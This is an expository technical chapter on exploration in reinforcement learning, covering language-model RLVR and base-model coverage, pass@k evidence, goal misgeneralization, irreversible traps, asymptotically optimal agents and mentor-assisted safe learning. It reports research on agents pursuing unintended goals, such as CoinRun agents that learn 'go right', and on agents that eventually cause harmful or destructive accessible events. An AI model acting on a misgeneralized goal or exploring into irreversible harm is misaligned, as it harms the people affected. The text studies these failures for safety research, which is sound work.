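*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and the transition is deterministic. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of just ten tokens, so training cannot visit every state and action infinitely often.

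Random actions do not help either. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) points out that random tokens produce incoherent text rather than new solutions. In practice, a language model explores by sampling from its own distribution, which at the start of reinforcement learning is the base model's distribution.

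In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\bar r$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation within the group, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets about $+2.6$ and each wrong answer about $-0.4$, and the update makes the correct answer more likely. If all eight are wrong, every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that the hardest problems, where the model most needs to learn something new, therefore provide no reward signal. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts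 gets a correct answer in less than 1% of groups of eight.

### How the base model limits training

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the base model's coverage with a relative of the concentrability coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the training objective. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one must sample from the base model to get a good one.

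They count the responses drawn from the model separately from the rewards collected. In the worst case, any algorithm that reaches the model only through sampling must draw about $C_{\text{cov}}$ responses, so good coverage is necessary for a reasonable running time. An algorithm that deliberately seeks informative responses can succeed with few rewards even when coverage is poor, but no one knows how to run existing algorithms of this kind quickly. Methods that passively sample from the current model need more rewards as well as more responses when coverage is poor.

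The objective in this analysis also penalizes moving away from the base model, with strength $\beta$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the base model's probability of any response by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. At that setting, even perfect training could raise the frequency of a response from one in a billion attempts to at most about one in 45,000.

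Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculate how many rewards are enough. In their model, each prompt has a single correct response of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$, and training adjusts only the last layer of the network. The margin $\gamma$ (not the discount factor here) measures how clearly the network's features separate the right next token from the wrong ones. If the base model gives the correct response with probability $\alpha$, a policy-gradient method can raise this to $1-\varepsilon$ with about

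$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward checks, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term pays for finding correct responses by chance, and the second for making the model reliable. Let the margin be 0.1 and the target error 1%. A base model that is right 1% of the time needs about 20,000 checks, and one that is right once in a million attempts needs about 100 million. If it does no better than random guessing, $\alpha$ is $k^{-N}$. For 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, the bound then exceeds $10^{194}$.

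Rewarding each correct step greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. A combination lock with three dials of ten digits can take 1,000 attempts if it opens only when every dial is right, but at most 30 if it clicks at each correct dial. Similarly, a reward after every token reduces the worst case from $k^N$ to roughly $Nk$, which lowers the bound in the last example to about 420,000 checks.

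The average error over all prompts depends on the prompts where the base model does worst. If it has practically no chance of answering 5% of them correctly, rewards for final answers can efficiently reduce the error to about 5%, but going further may take a number of checks that is exponential in $N$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm that has only the base model and final-answer rewards can do much better, so this limit is not specific to policy gradients.

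They also tested the prediction on an artificial task with responses of 128 tokens, a vocabulary of 32 and 32 clusters of prompts. On four clusters, the base model's chance of a correct response was below $10^{-12}$. After 4,000 training steps with 1,024 responses each, final-answer rewards had not improved performance on any of the four, while step-by-step rewards had raised average performance across them.

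The exponential bound applies to the hardest problems that fit the assumptions. If problems require some of the same skills, training on easy ones can raise $\alpha$ on hard ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this is how RLVR reaches previously inaccessible solutions. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each step right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the probability per step to 0.95, it succeeds about once in 13 attempts.

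### Adding and removing the target behaviour

Most studies use the base model's existing coverage, but Clay and colleagues changed it. In their first task, models had to produce a particular film quotation and were rewarded only for the complete text. They trained one version of each model ("seeded") on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were the quotation, and trained another version ("suppressed") not to produce it. The table shows how often the models produced the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

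| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Seeded, before | Seeded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The suppressed versions all began and ended at 0%. Size did not make up for missing coverage, since the largest model was the only unmodified one that learned nothing.

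A reward for partial similarity to the quotation brought the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%. But on the seeded version this reward did worse than the all-or-nothing one, probably because near misses already earned most of the available reward. Making a reward easier to learn from may also make it a less accurate measure of what the designer wants.

Their second task was a single problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Training with rewards for the final answer raised this to 10.2%, and adding partial credit for five steps of the solution raised it to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues conclude that good enough rewards can teach behaviour with almost no support in the base model. Their results support a narrower claim, because the base model already solved the problem about once in 26 attempts, someone who knew the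 solution had chosen the steps to reward, and the model was tested on the same problem it was trained on. The suppressed model, which started at 0%, stayed there even with partial credit, although its average reward rose to about 0.6.

### The evidence from repeated sampling

To find out whether ordinary RLVR goes beyond the base model, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

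$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that RLVR improves pass@1, but that base models catch up with the trained models and often overtake them as the number of samples $k$ grows. The base models could already produce the reasoning found in the trained models' answers. Six RLVR algorithms gave similar results, but training on a stronger model's solutions extended what a model could solve.

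Later work, including *Flat-RLVR* (2026), has found the same pattern. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems. On the MATH-500 benchmark, GRPO raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 77.5% and lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%. On AIME 2025, pass@1 rose from 7.4% to 10.8% and pass@256 fell from 53.3% to 46.7%. That fall is only two problems out of 30, but on the larger OlympiadBench a simpler policy-gradient method lowered pass@256 from 78.5% to 68.7%.

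The same paper explains why pass@256 falls, and its explanation weakens the case against RLVR. Training used eight attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is 1 to about 14 decimal places, so more training on that problem cannot raise that score. But the training makes the model's most common solutions more likely and others less likely, a loss of variety that a later section discusses. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

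A falling total can therefore hide gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that a fair number of the problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. This was possible because they gave each wrong answer a reward of $-1$ without subtracting the group's mean, so training made the sampled errors less likely.

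Not every run shows a decline. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 checkpoints on school mathematics problems. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the high pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but the increase fits a modest extension of its abilities equally well. Their better evidence is that simple classifiers applied to the model's internals detected planted reasoning errors about equally well at every checkpoint. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and active by the end.

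Pass@256 is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so if it solves the problem later, it may seem to have gained an ability it already had. Lucky guesses can also make a model seem to have an ability it lacks. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem within 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

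Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests that the two camps are describing models in different states. If a model already samples complete solutions, RLVR mostly makes them more frequent. If it has mastered each component skill but rarely combines them, RLVR can teach the combination, as long as the model samples some complete solutions during training. In Qu's experiments with small models, some that performed every component reliably still learned nothing because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples was enough to start learning. A model that also lacks the component skills probably needs other training first.

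### Widening the base model's coverage

Worked examples also help larger models. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues used repeated sampling to find problems at or just beyond the edge of a model's ability, trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The gain is partly due to the teacher's solutions, which the models could not find themselves.

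Other methods change how the model explores. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) add a bonus to the reward when the model's internal representation of a response differs from those of the other responses in its group. This bonus is the language-model counterpart of extra reward for rarely tried actions. It removed the decline at large $k$, and on AIME 2024 the model trained with it solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a GRPO-trained model did in 256.

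Dilkes and colleagues instead add one of five general instructions, such as a suggestion to look for symmetry, to some of the training prompts. They then train the model to reproduce the successful answers without the instruction. A model with 1.7 billion parameters was 5.0% more accurate, in relative terms, than with a standard method. A model with 4 billion parameters showed no gain over the standard method, and the instructions had not increased its base model's pass@256 either.

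### When several goals fit the same training data

Rewards influence learning only through the states and actions that occur in training. Two reward functions that agree on all of these produce the same updates and the same trained policy, whichever one the designer meant. With a lookup table and infinite visitation, every state-action pair occurs, so this ambiguity disappears. A neural network trained on only some of these pairs must generalise to new states, and the reward does not determine how.

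The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco and colleagues. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The agents could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but their behaviour fitted the goal "go right" better than "get the coin". Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

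This failure differs from reward mismatch because the reward function matched what the designers wanted, rewarding the agent for reaching the coin wherever it was. Under that reward, the policy was close to optimal on the training levels but suboptimal on the new ones. Training on levels with the coin in other places could have helped, but changing the reward function would not have.

Similarly, when a language model is trained with a program that checks only final answers, a sound derivation gets the same reward as a flawed one that happens to end in the right number, so training cannot distinguish the two unless the flawed method sometimes gives a wrong answer. Training can also leave behaviour outside its prompts largely unchanged. When Clay and colleagues gave a version of OLMo 3 random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its score on a school mathematics test fell from 86% to about 32%,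 but its general knowledge score fell only from about 65% to 62% and its instruction-following score from about 79% to 77%. When they used 10,000 prompts of many kinds, all three scores collapsed.

A few informative training examples may not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that an agent with the wrong goal can be almost optimal in training if situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare. Suppose the coin is at the end of all but one of 1,000 levels, and reaching it is worth 1. An agent that always runs right and misses the coin on that one level averages 0.999, so training on the average reward gives it little incentive to change.

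The paper proposes training the agent to minimize its worst-case regret, where the regret on a level is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. The regret on the unusual level is 1, however rare that level is. The training process looks for levels where the agent's regret seems high and presents them more often. The paper compares this method experimentally with ordinary training on randomly generated levels and concludes that regret-based training is a promising way to prevent goal misgeneralization. The method still depends on another kind of coverage, because the level generator must be able to produce a level in which the coin is not at the end.

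## Environments where mistakes cannot be undone

Every exploration method so far relies on the agent being able to recover from the actions it tries. State A of the two-state example could have a third action, "jump", that leads to a pit where every reward is 0 and no action leads out. An epsilon-greedy learner with $\epsilon = 0.1$ would pick "jump" on about one visit to A in 30, so it would have about a 3% chance of avoiding the pit through 100 visits.

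Exploring less and less often may not help. If the exploration probability falls as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of visits to A, a learner that keeps returning to A is still certain to jump eventually. If it falls as $1/n^2$, the learner has about a 54% chance of never jumping, but it may never learn that B is better. Either way, the convergence theorem for Q-learning does not apply, because the learner can try "jump" only once in a single run without resets.

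### From ergodic to multichain environments

Theorists exclude such pits with assumptions about which states an agent can reach from which others. The table lists the usual assumptions from strictest to loosest, each with a version of the example that satisfies it but no stricter one.

| Class of MDP | Condition | Version of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Under every policy, the agent keeps returning to every state, with no fixed rhythm | The original two states, if every action had a 1% chance of doing what the other one does (this would make the original ergodic) |
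| Communicating | From every state, some policy leads to every other state | The original two states |
| Weakly communicating | Communicating, apart from states that the agent leaves for good whatever it does | The agent starts in a hall, and every action there leads to A |
| Multichain | Some policy can end in one of several sets of states with no way between them | State A has the "jump" action |

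In the last version, a policy that flips a coin in A to choose between jumping and moving permanently to B can end in either place. In the hall version, A and B together also form a trap, since no action leads from either one back to the hall. But every policy ends up in that trap, so entering it is never the result of a mistaken action.

Authors do not use these words consistently. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) calls an MDP ergodic when every policy mixes all the states, as in the table. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) calls it ergodic when some policy leads from any state to any other, which is the table's definition of communicating. The original two-state example is ergodic only in the second sense, because an agent that always stays never sees the other state.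 Yu and colleagues define "multichain" so broadly that it covers all the other classes, while papers on irreversible mistakes use it to signal that traps are possible.

A stricter assumption usually allows a better guarantee. For problems with safety constraints and few states, Yu and colleagues report that efficient algorithms lose on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ reward over $T$ steps in ergodic MDPs, but $T^{2/3}$ in weakly communicating ones. Ignoring constants, that is a loss of 1,000 versus 10,000 over a million steps.

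### Travel time and regret

When an agent learns in one continuous run, theorists usually compare its reward at each step with $\rho^*$, the best long-run average reward that any policy can earn:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\rho^* - r_t\right)$$

An agent that goes to the wrong place must travel back, and it earns little on the way. The diameter $D$ measures the worst such journey. It is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, when the agent takes the fastest route:

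$$D = \max_{s \neq s'}\, \min_\pi\, \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s'\right]$$

Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, cite a result from 2008 that no algorithm can guarantee regret below about $\sqrt{DSAT}$ over $T$ steps in an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions. With 100 states, 10 actions, a million steps and rewards between 0 and 1, a diameter of 10 gives 100,000, or 0.1 per step. A diameter of 1,000 gives a million, the maximum possible total reward. If the agent can enter a state it cannot leave, the diameter is infinite, and any upper bound that contains $D$ no longer limits regret.

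Later bounds replace the diameter with a smaller number, the span, which is the most total reward an agent can lose by starting in a bad state if it then acts optimally. A remote state that is not worth visiting increases the diameter but may not increase the span. In the original two-state example, an agent that starts in A instead of B loses 2 units of reward in total, however long the run. With the span in place of $D$, the best possible rate is about $\sqrt{\text{span} \times SAT}$.

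Reaching that rate can take a very long time. The first efficient algorithm to achieve it without knowing the span in advance is guaranteed to do so only after about $\text{span}^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$ steps. With 10 states, 2 actions and a span of 10, this is about $10^{56}$ steps. Zamir and colleagues reduce the number to $\text{span}^2S^3A$, or 200,000 in this example. In deterministic environments, their algorithm's regret hardly grows with $T$.

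But these results assume a weakly communicating MDP. The version with the pit, though also deterministic, doesn't meet that assumption. After a single jump, the agent earns 2 units less reward on every later step, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$ and its average loss per step never shrinks.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

A better algorithm cannot remove this difficulty. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates it with an agent that has two untried actions. One leads to "Heaven", where the reward is 1 on every later step, and the other leads to "Hell", where it is always 0, but the agent cannot tell which is which.

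Suppose two worlds differ only in whether action $a$ or action $b$ is good. The agent has seen nothing when it first acts, so it picks $a$ with the same probability $p$ in both worlds. Its expected regret is $(1-p)(T-1)$ in the world where $a$ is good and $p(T-1)$ in the other. These sum to $T-1$, so for any $p$ the expected regret is at least $(T-1)/2$ in one of the worlds.

Suppose the agent also has a third action, which gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the state unchanged. An agent that always takes this action never enters Hell, but it receives about 0.5 less reward per step than an agent in Heaven. Its regret is therefore as high as that of an agent that flips a coin. Safety and low regret are different goals here, and no algorithm can guarantee low regret without further information.

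### Why a trapped agent can count as optimal

One response is to weaken the standard. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, studied agents that must cope with any environment a computer program could simulate, with no Markov property, no stationarity and no way back from mistakes. They call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t)\right] = 0$$

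Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, and the values are discounted rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weak version requires only that this gap's average over time goes to zero, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes if they become rare enough.

Both values are calculated from the agent's own history. Once the agent is in the pit, both it and the best policy earn 0 from there, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter point this out and add that PAC algorithms for arbitrary finite MDPs have the same problem. So does a version of regret that compares the agent with the best policy from each state the agent visits, because it ignores the loss from having entered a trap. According to Zamir and colleagues, algorithms can keep this regret low in any finite MDP.

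Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy meets even the lenient standard of strong asymptotic optimality, at least when the discounting scheme is computable. In their proof's first environment, "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0, so an agent that meets the standard must eventually stop taking long runs of "down". A second environment is identical except that a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent never discovers this and keeps receiving at most 0.5.

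The argument need not apply to a policy that acts partly at random, because such a policy can explore less and less often without ever stopping. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this idea to build Inq, the first agent proved to be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

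### The danger of trying everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* proves a theorem about strongly asymptotically optimal agents in environments that satisfy the "No Heaven" assumption, which rules out rewards that stay near the maximum forever. For any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer bring about its own destruction.

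An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps coming up in which a fixed, finite plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, then eventually either the agent is destroyed or such situations stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because they argue that any capable agent in the real world could destroy itself if it tried.

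The proof first shows that the agent carries out every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. Suppose instead that the agent stops carrying out some plan in such a situation after, say, 12 attempts. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the 13th attempt, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it cannot tell the two environments apart. In the second environment, it repeatedly has the chance to reach a value of 1 but gets less. This contradicts strong asymptotic optimality, which must hold in every computable environment.

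If each attempt at a plan destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon > 0$, the agent's chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the chance of survival is below 1% after 500 attempts.

The argument applies equally to outcomes other than destruction, such as harm to someone else, as long as the agent remains able to cause them. Nearly the same result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, except that the opportunities to cause such outcomes must take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

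The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that already gets the maximum reward has no reason to look for a higher one. In the two-state example, an agent that knows no reward can exceed 2 is in heaven once it settles in B, and has no reason to jump. The assumption still allows occasional maximal rewards, so it is plausible for most tasks. Dropping it would not protect any of the asymptotically optimal agents known when the paper appeared, since Cohen and colleagues note that all of them try everything anyway.

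The theorem depends more on the requirement that the agent do well in every computable environment. If the designer can rule out secret paradises that open on the 13th attempt, the agent has no need to make that attempt. The theorem does not cover Q-learning, which is not asymptotically optimal in this general sense, although infinite visitation has a similar effect in a finite MDP with a pit. The word "incapacitated" is also questionable. A fence around the pit would make the fall inaccessible without making the agent any less capable at its task. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an event may become inaccessible for reasons unrelated to a loss of capacity.

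### An agent that stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent weighs the possible environments by their probability and maximises its expected reward, so it does not have to try everything. The best-known theoretical example is AIXI, which considers all computable environments and may stop exploring when further exploration would lower its expected reward.

Cohen and colleagues give a small example. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent gives even odds that this time never comes. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are again scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At the start, the agent gives the second action a 25% chance of paying already. Trying it once and acting on the result is worth

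$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

which is more than the 0.5 from never trying it. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never pay is now $102/103$, and another try is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.9 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

The agent therefore never tries the second action again. If that action starts giving reward at step 200, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

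This example has no pit, and an extra try costs only half a unit of reward. When a try might be fatal, the same calculation can rule it out from the start. That makes the agent only as careful as its prior probabilities, though. If it starts out confident that an untried action leads to Heaven, it will take that action. (A later section covers priors that leave out the true environment altogether.)

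### Resets and prior knowledge

The simplest way to make mistakes recoverable is to reset the environment. If every episode lasts at most $H$ steps and then starts afresh, one mistake loses at most $H$ steps' worth of reward. A simulator can be reset automatically, but a robot usually needs a person to reset it.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies robot-learning tasks with mistakes the robot cannot undo, such as pushing an object off the table, where its arm cannot pick it up again. The paper's method, PAINT, lets the agent decide when to call for a reset. A person then resets the environment and labels some of the agent's visited states as reversible or irreversible. Once a state is irreversible, every later state in the run is too, so a binary search can find the first irreversible state. For a run of 10,000 steps, this takes about 14 labels.

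The agent trains a classifier on the labels and gives every irreversible state a value lower than any sequence of rewards in the task could produce. On difficult object-manipulation tasks, the agents needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods needed.

PAINT's guarantee is much weaker than its results. If the classifier's error is at most $\delta$ everywhere, the learned policy loses at most about $2\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$ when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the extra penalty is small. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 1%, this bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because no policy can lose more than 100. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require an error of 0.005%. The method also needs someone who can get the agent out of irreversible states, because the agent has to enter some of them to learn which they are.

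Other researchers give the agent knowledge in advance. In some work, reviewed by Plaut and colleagues, the agent knows exactly which actions are unsafe. In other work, it starts with one fully safe policy and learns better ones with the help of periodic resets. Another approach, reviewed by Cohen and colleagues, limits the agent to actions after which it can probably return to its current state. This would keep an agent in A out of the pit, but it would also keep it out of B if the way back from B were closed, even though B is the best place to be.

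### Asking a mentor

In many applications, someone already knows which actions are dangerous. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, never observes its rewards, never gets a reset, and may never see the same state twice. Regret is now the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each follows its own path, so an agent that enters Hell can have high regret even if it then acts as well as possible there. The goal is for both the regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than $T$.

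A mentor alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that an agent that asks at a vanishing rate can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor always avoids one. The positive results therefore add two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples, which is a form of realizability. What the mentor does in one state must also be a reasonable guide to similar states, which the researchers call local generalization. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

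$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert$$

Suppose a doctor has judged a 3 mm spot on an X-ray to be harmless. The same judgement is probably safe for a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place. If the risk rises sharply at 3 mm, describing the spot in millimetres violates the condition, and the two cases need a description that places them further apart.

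The proof has three steps, each of which reduces a harder problem to an easier one.

1. **Predicting the mentor with occasional feedback.** An agent that hears the right answer after every prediction makes very few mistakes if the mentor's policy is in its class, at most in proportion to $\log T$. If it instead asks on about $k$ of the $T$ steps, chosen at random, the number of mistakes rises by a factor of about $T/k$.
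2. **Avoiding catastrophe.** Before acting on a prediction, the agent checks whether it has seen the mentor take the same action in a state within distance $\varepsilon$. If not, it asks and does what the mentor does. By local generalization, each remaining mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk of catastrophe.
3. **Earning reward.** One irreversible mistake can cost the reward of all the remaining steps. The regret is therefore at most about $T$ times the total extra risk from the second step, plus the cost of the mistakes themselves.

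The designer must now choose $k$ and $\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes mistakes less dangerous, but the agent then needs more examples to cover the space of states, up to about $1/\varepsilon^n$ in $n$ dimensions. Plaut and colleagues choose $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about $T/k = T^{1/(2n+2)}$ mistakes, and the extra risk is

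$$\varepsilon \times \frac{T}{k} = T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}$$

Multiplying by $T$ gives a regret of about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, and the number of questions grows at the same rate.

The extra risk over the whole run gets smaller as $T$ grows, even though a longer run offers more chances to fail. This is because the designer sets $\varepsilon$ and $k$ in advance for the length of the run, so an agent built for a longer run is more cautious from its first step.

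Growing more slowly than $T$ is enough for the theorem, but the difference can be tiny:

| Dimensions $n$ | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Steps until the agent asks only 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 32,000 | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 0.83 | 100,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 0.95 | 530,000 | $10^{44}$ |

Irreversibility does not seem to cause these slow rates. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 result for infinitely many states has the same exponent, although it assumes the agent can recover from every mistake. Both methods must cover a space whose volume grows exponentially with its dimension. An initial set of examples from the mentor could considerably reduce the number of questions.

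The agent must also measure perfectly how far a new state is from the ones it knows, which is a more practical obstacle because reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem. The agent must observe the full state as well. And since it learns only from the mentor's actions, the theorem guarantees performance close to the mentor's, whether the mentor is good or mediocre.

### Other guarantees with a mentor

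Two papers from 2019 proved regret bounds for agents that can get help in environments with traps. Both assume finitely many states, and their bounds grow in proportion to the number of states. In the paper by Maillard and colleagues, the agent asks for demonstrations that continue from its current state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell object that this bound depends on how bad an irreversible action can be, so in the worst case both the regret and the amount of help grow in proportion to $T$.

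In the other paper, by Kosoy, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. If the mentor always acts safely and has some chance of taking the best action, the agent can approach optimal reward even though the mentor is not optimal. To do this, the agent must calculate the probability of each possible environment, and the paper assumes there are finitely many.

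Cohen and colleagues drop the restriction to finitely many states. Their agent, Mentee, considers all computable environments and never explores on its own. It is more likely to hand control to the mentor when it expects to learn something by watching. When it keeps control, it takes the action it currently believes to be best. Because its prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over control goes to zero. In the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's.

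This comparison, like asymptotic optimality, starts from Mentee's own history, so if Mentee has already fallen into a pit, it only needs to do as well as the mentor would in the same pit. If the mentor is careful, exploration cannot put Mentee there, but a mistaken belief about an action it has not seen could. Cohen and colleagues say that they do not guarantee the agent's overall safety. Plaut and colleagues do count the harm of falling in, but they need stronger assumptions about the mentor and the states.

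An experiment with Mentee shows how much a weak mentor can help. The agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid in which some cells gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of $-30$ on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of the steps.

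The mentor in this experiment had perfect knowledge of the danger. A human mentor might avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it never occurs to them, and then fail to recognise the danger when the agent proposes it. Cohen and colleagues give this as a reason to let the mentor act instead of only vetoing the agent's choices.

### Training with resets, deployment without them

Most reinforcement learning avoids these problems during training by resetting the environment. A language model cannot take back a token within an answer, but every new attempt starts from a fresh prompt. An agent in a simulator can fall into the same pit a thousand times and learn an accurate value for the action that leads there. This is a safe way to learn about the hazards that the simulator includes.

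Training with resets can also favor a plan that does badly in deployment. Suppose that jumping into the pit gives an immediate reward of 5, that training adds up rewards without discounting, and that every episode starts in A and lasts ten steps. The best plan is to go to B, stay there for seven steps, return to A and jump on the last step, for a total of 19. Without the jump, an agent can earn at most 18. In training, the reset puts the agent back in A, so jumping on the last step loses no later reward. In a deployed run that continues, the same plan earns 19 in the first ten steps and nothing afterward.

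This is a reward mismatch, because the training objective includes only rewards received before the reset. If it also included the rewards that would have followed without a reset, jumping from A would be worth 5 and going to B would be worth 18, at a discount factor of 0.9.

A better objective does not help with hazards that never appeared in training. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations once it is deployed, however carefully its designers controlled the training environment. If the agent keeps exploring in those situations, it may do irreversible harm, but if its designers freeze its policy, it will act on untested value estimates.

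Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising a child. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly free of irreversible dangers, so that the child could break an arm but not a neck. By the time parents stop protecting the child this way, the child should know enough to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try.

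## When the average over many runs misleads about a single run

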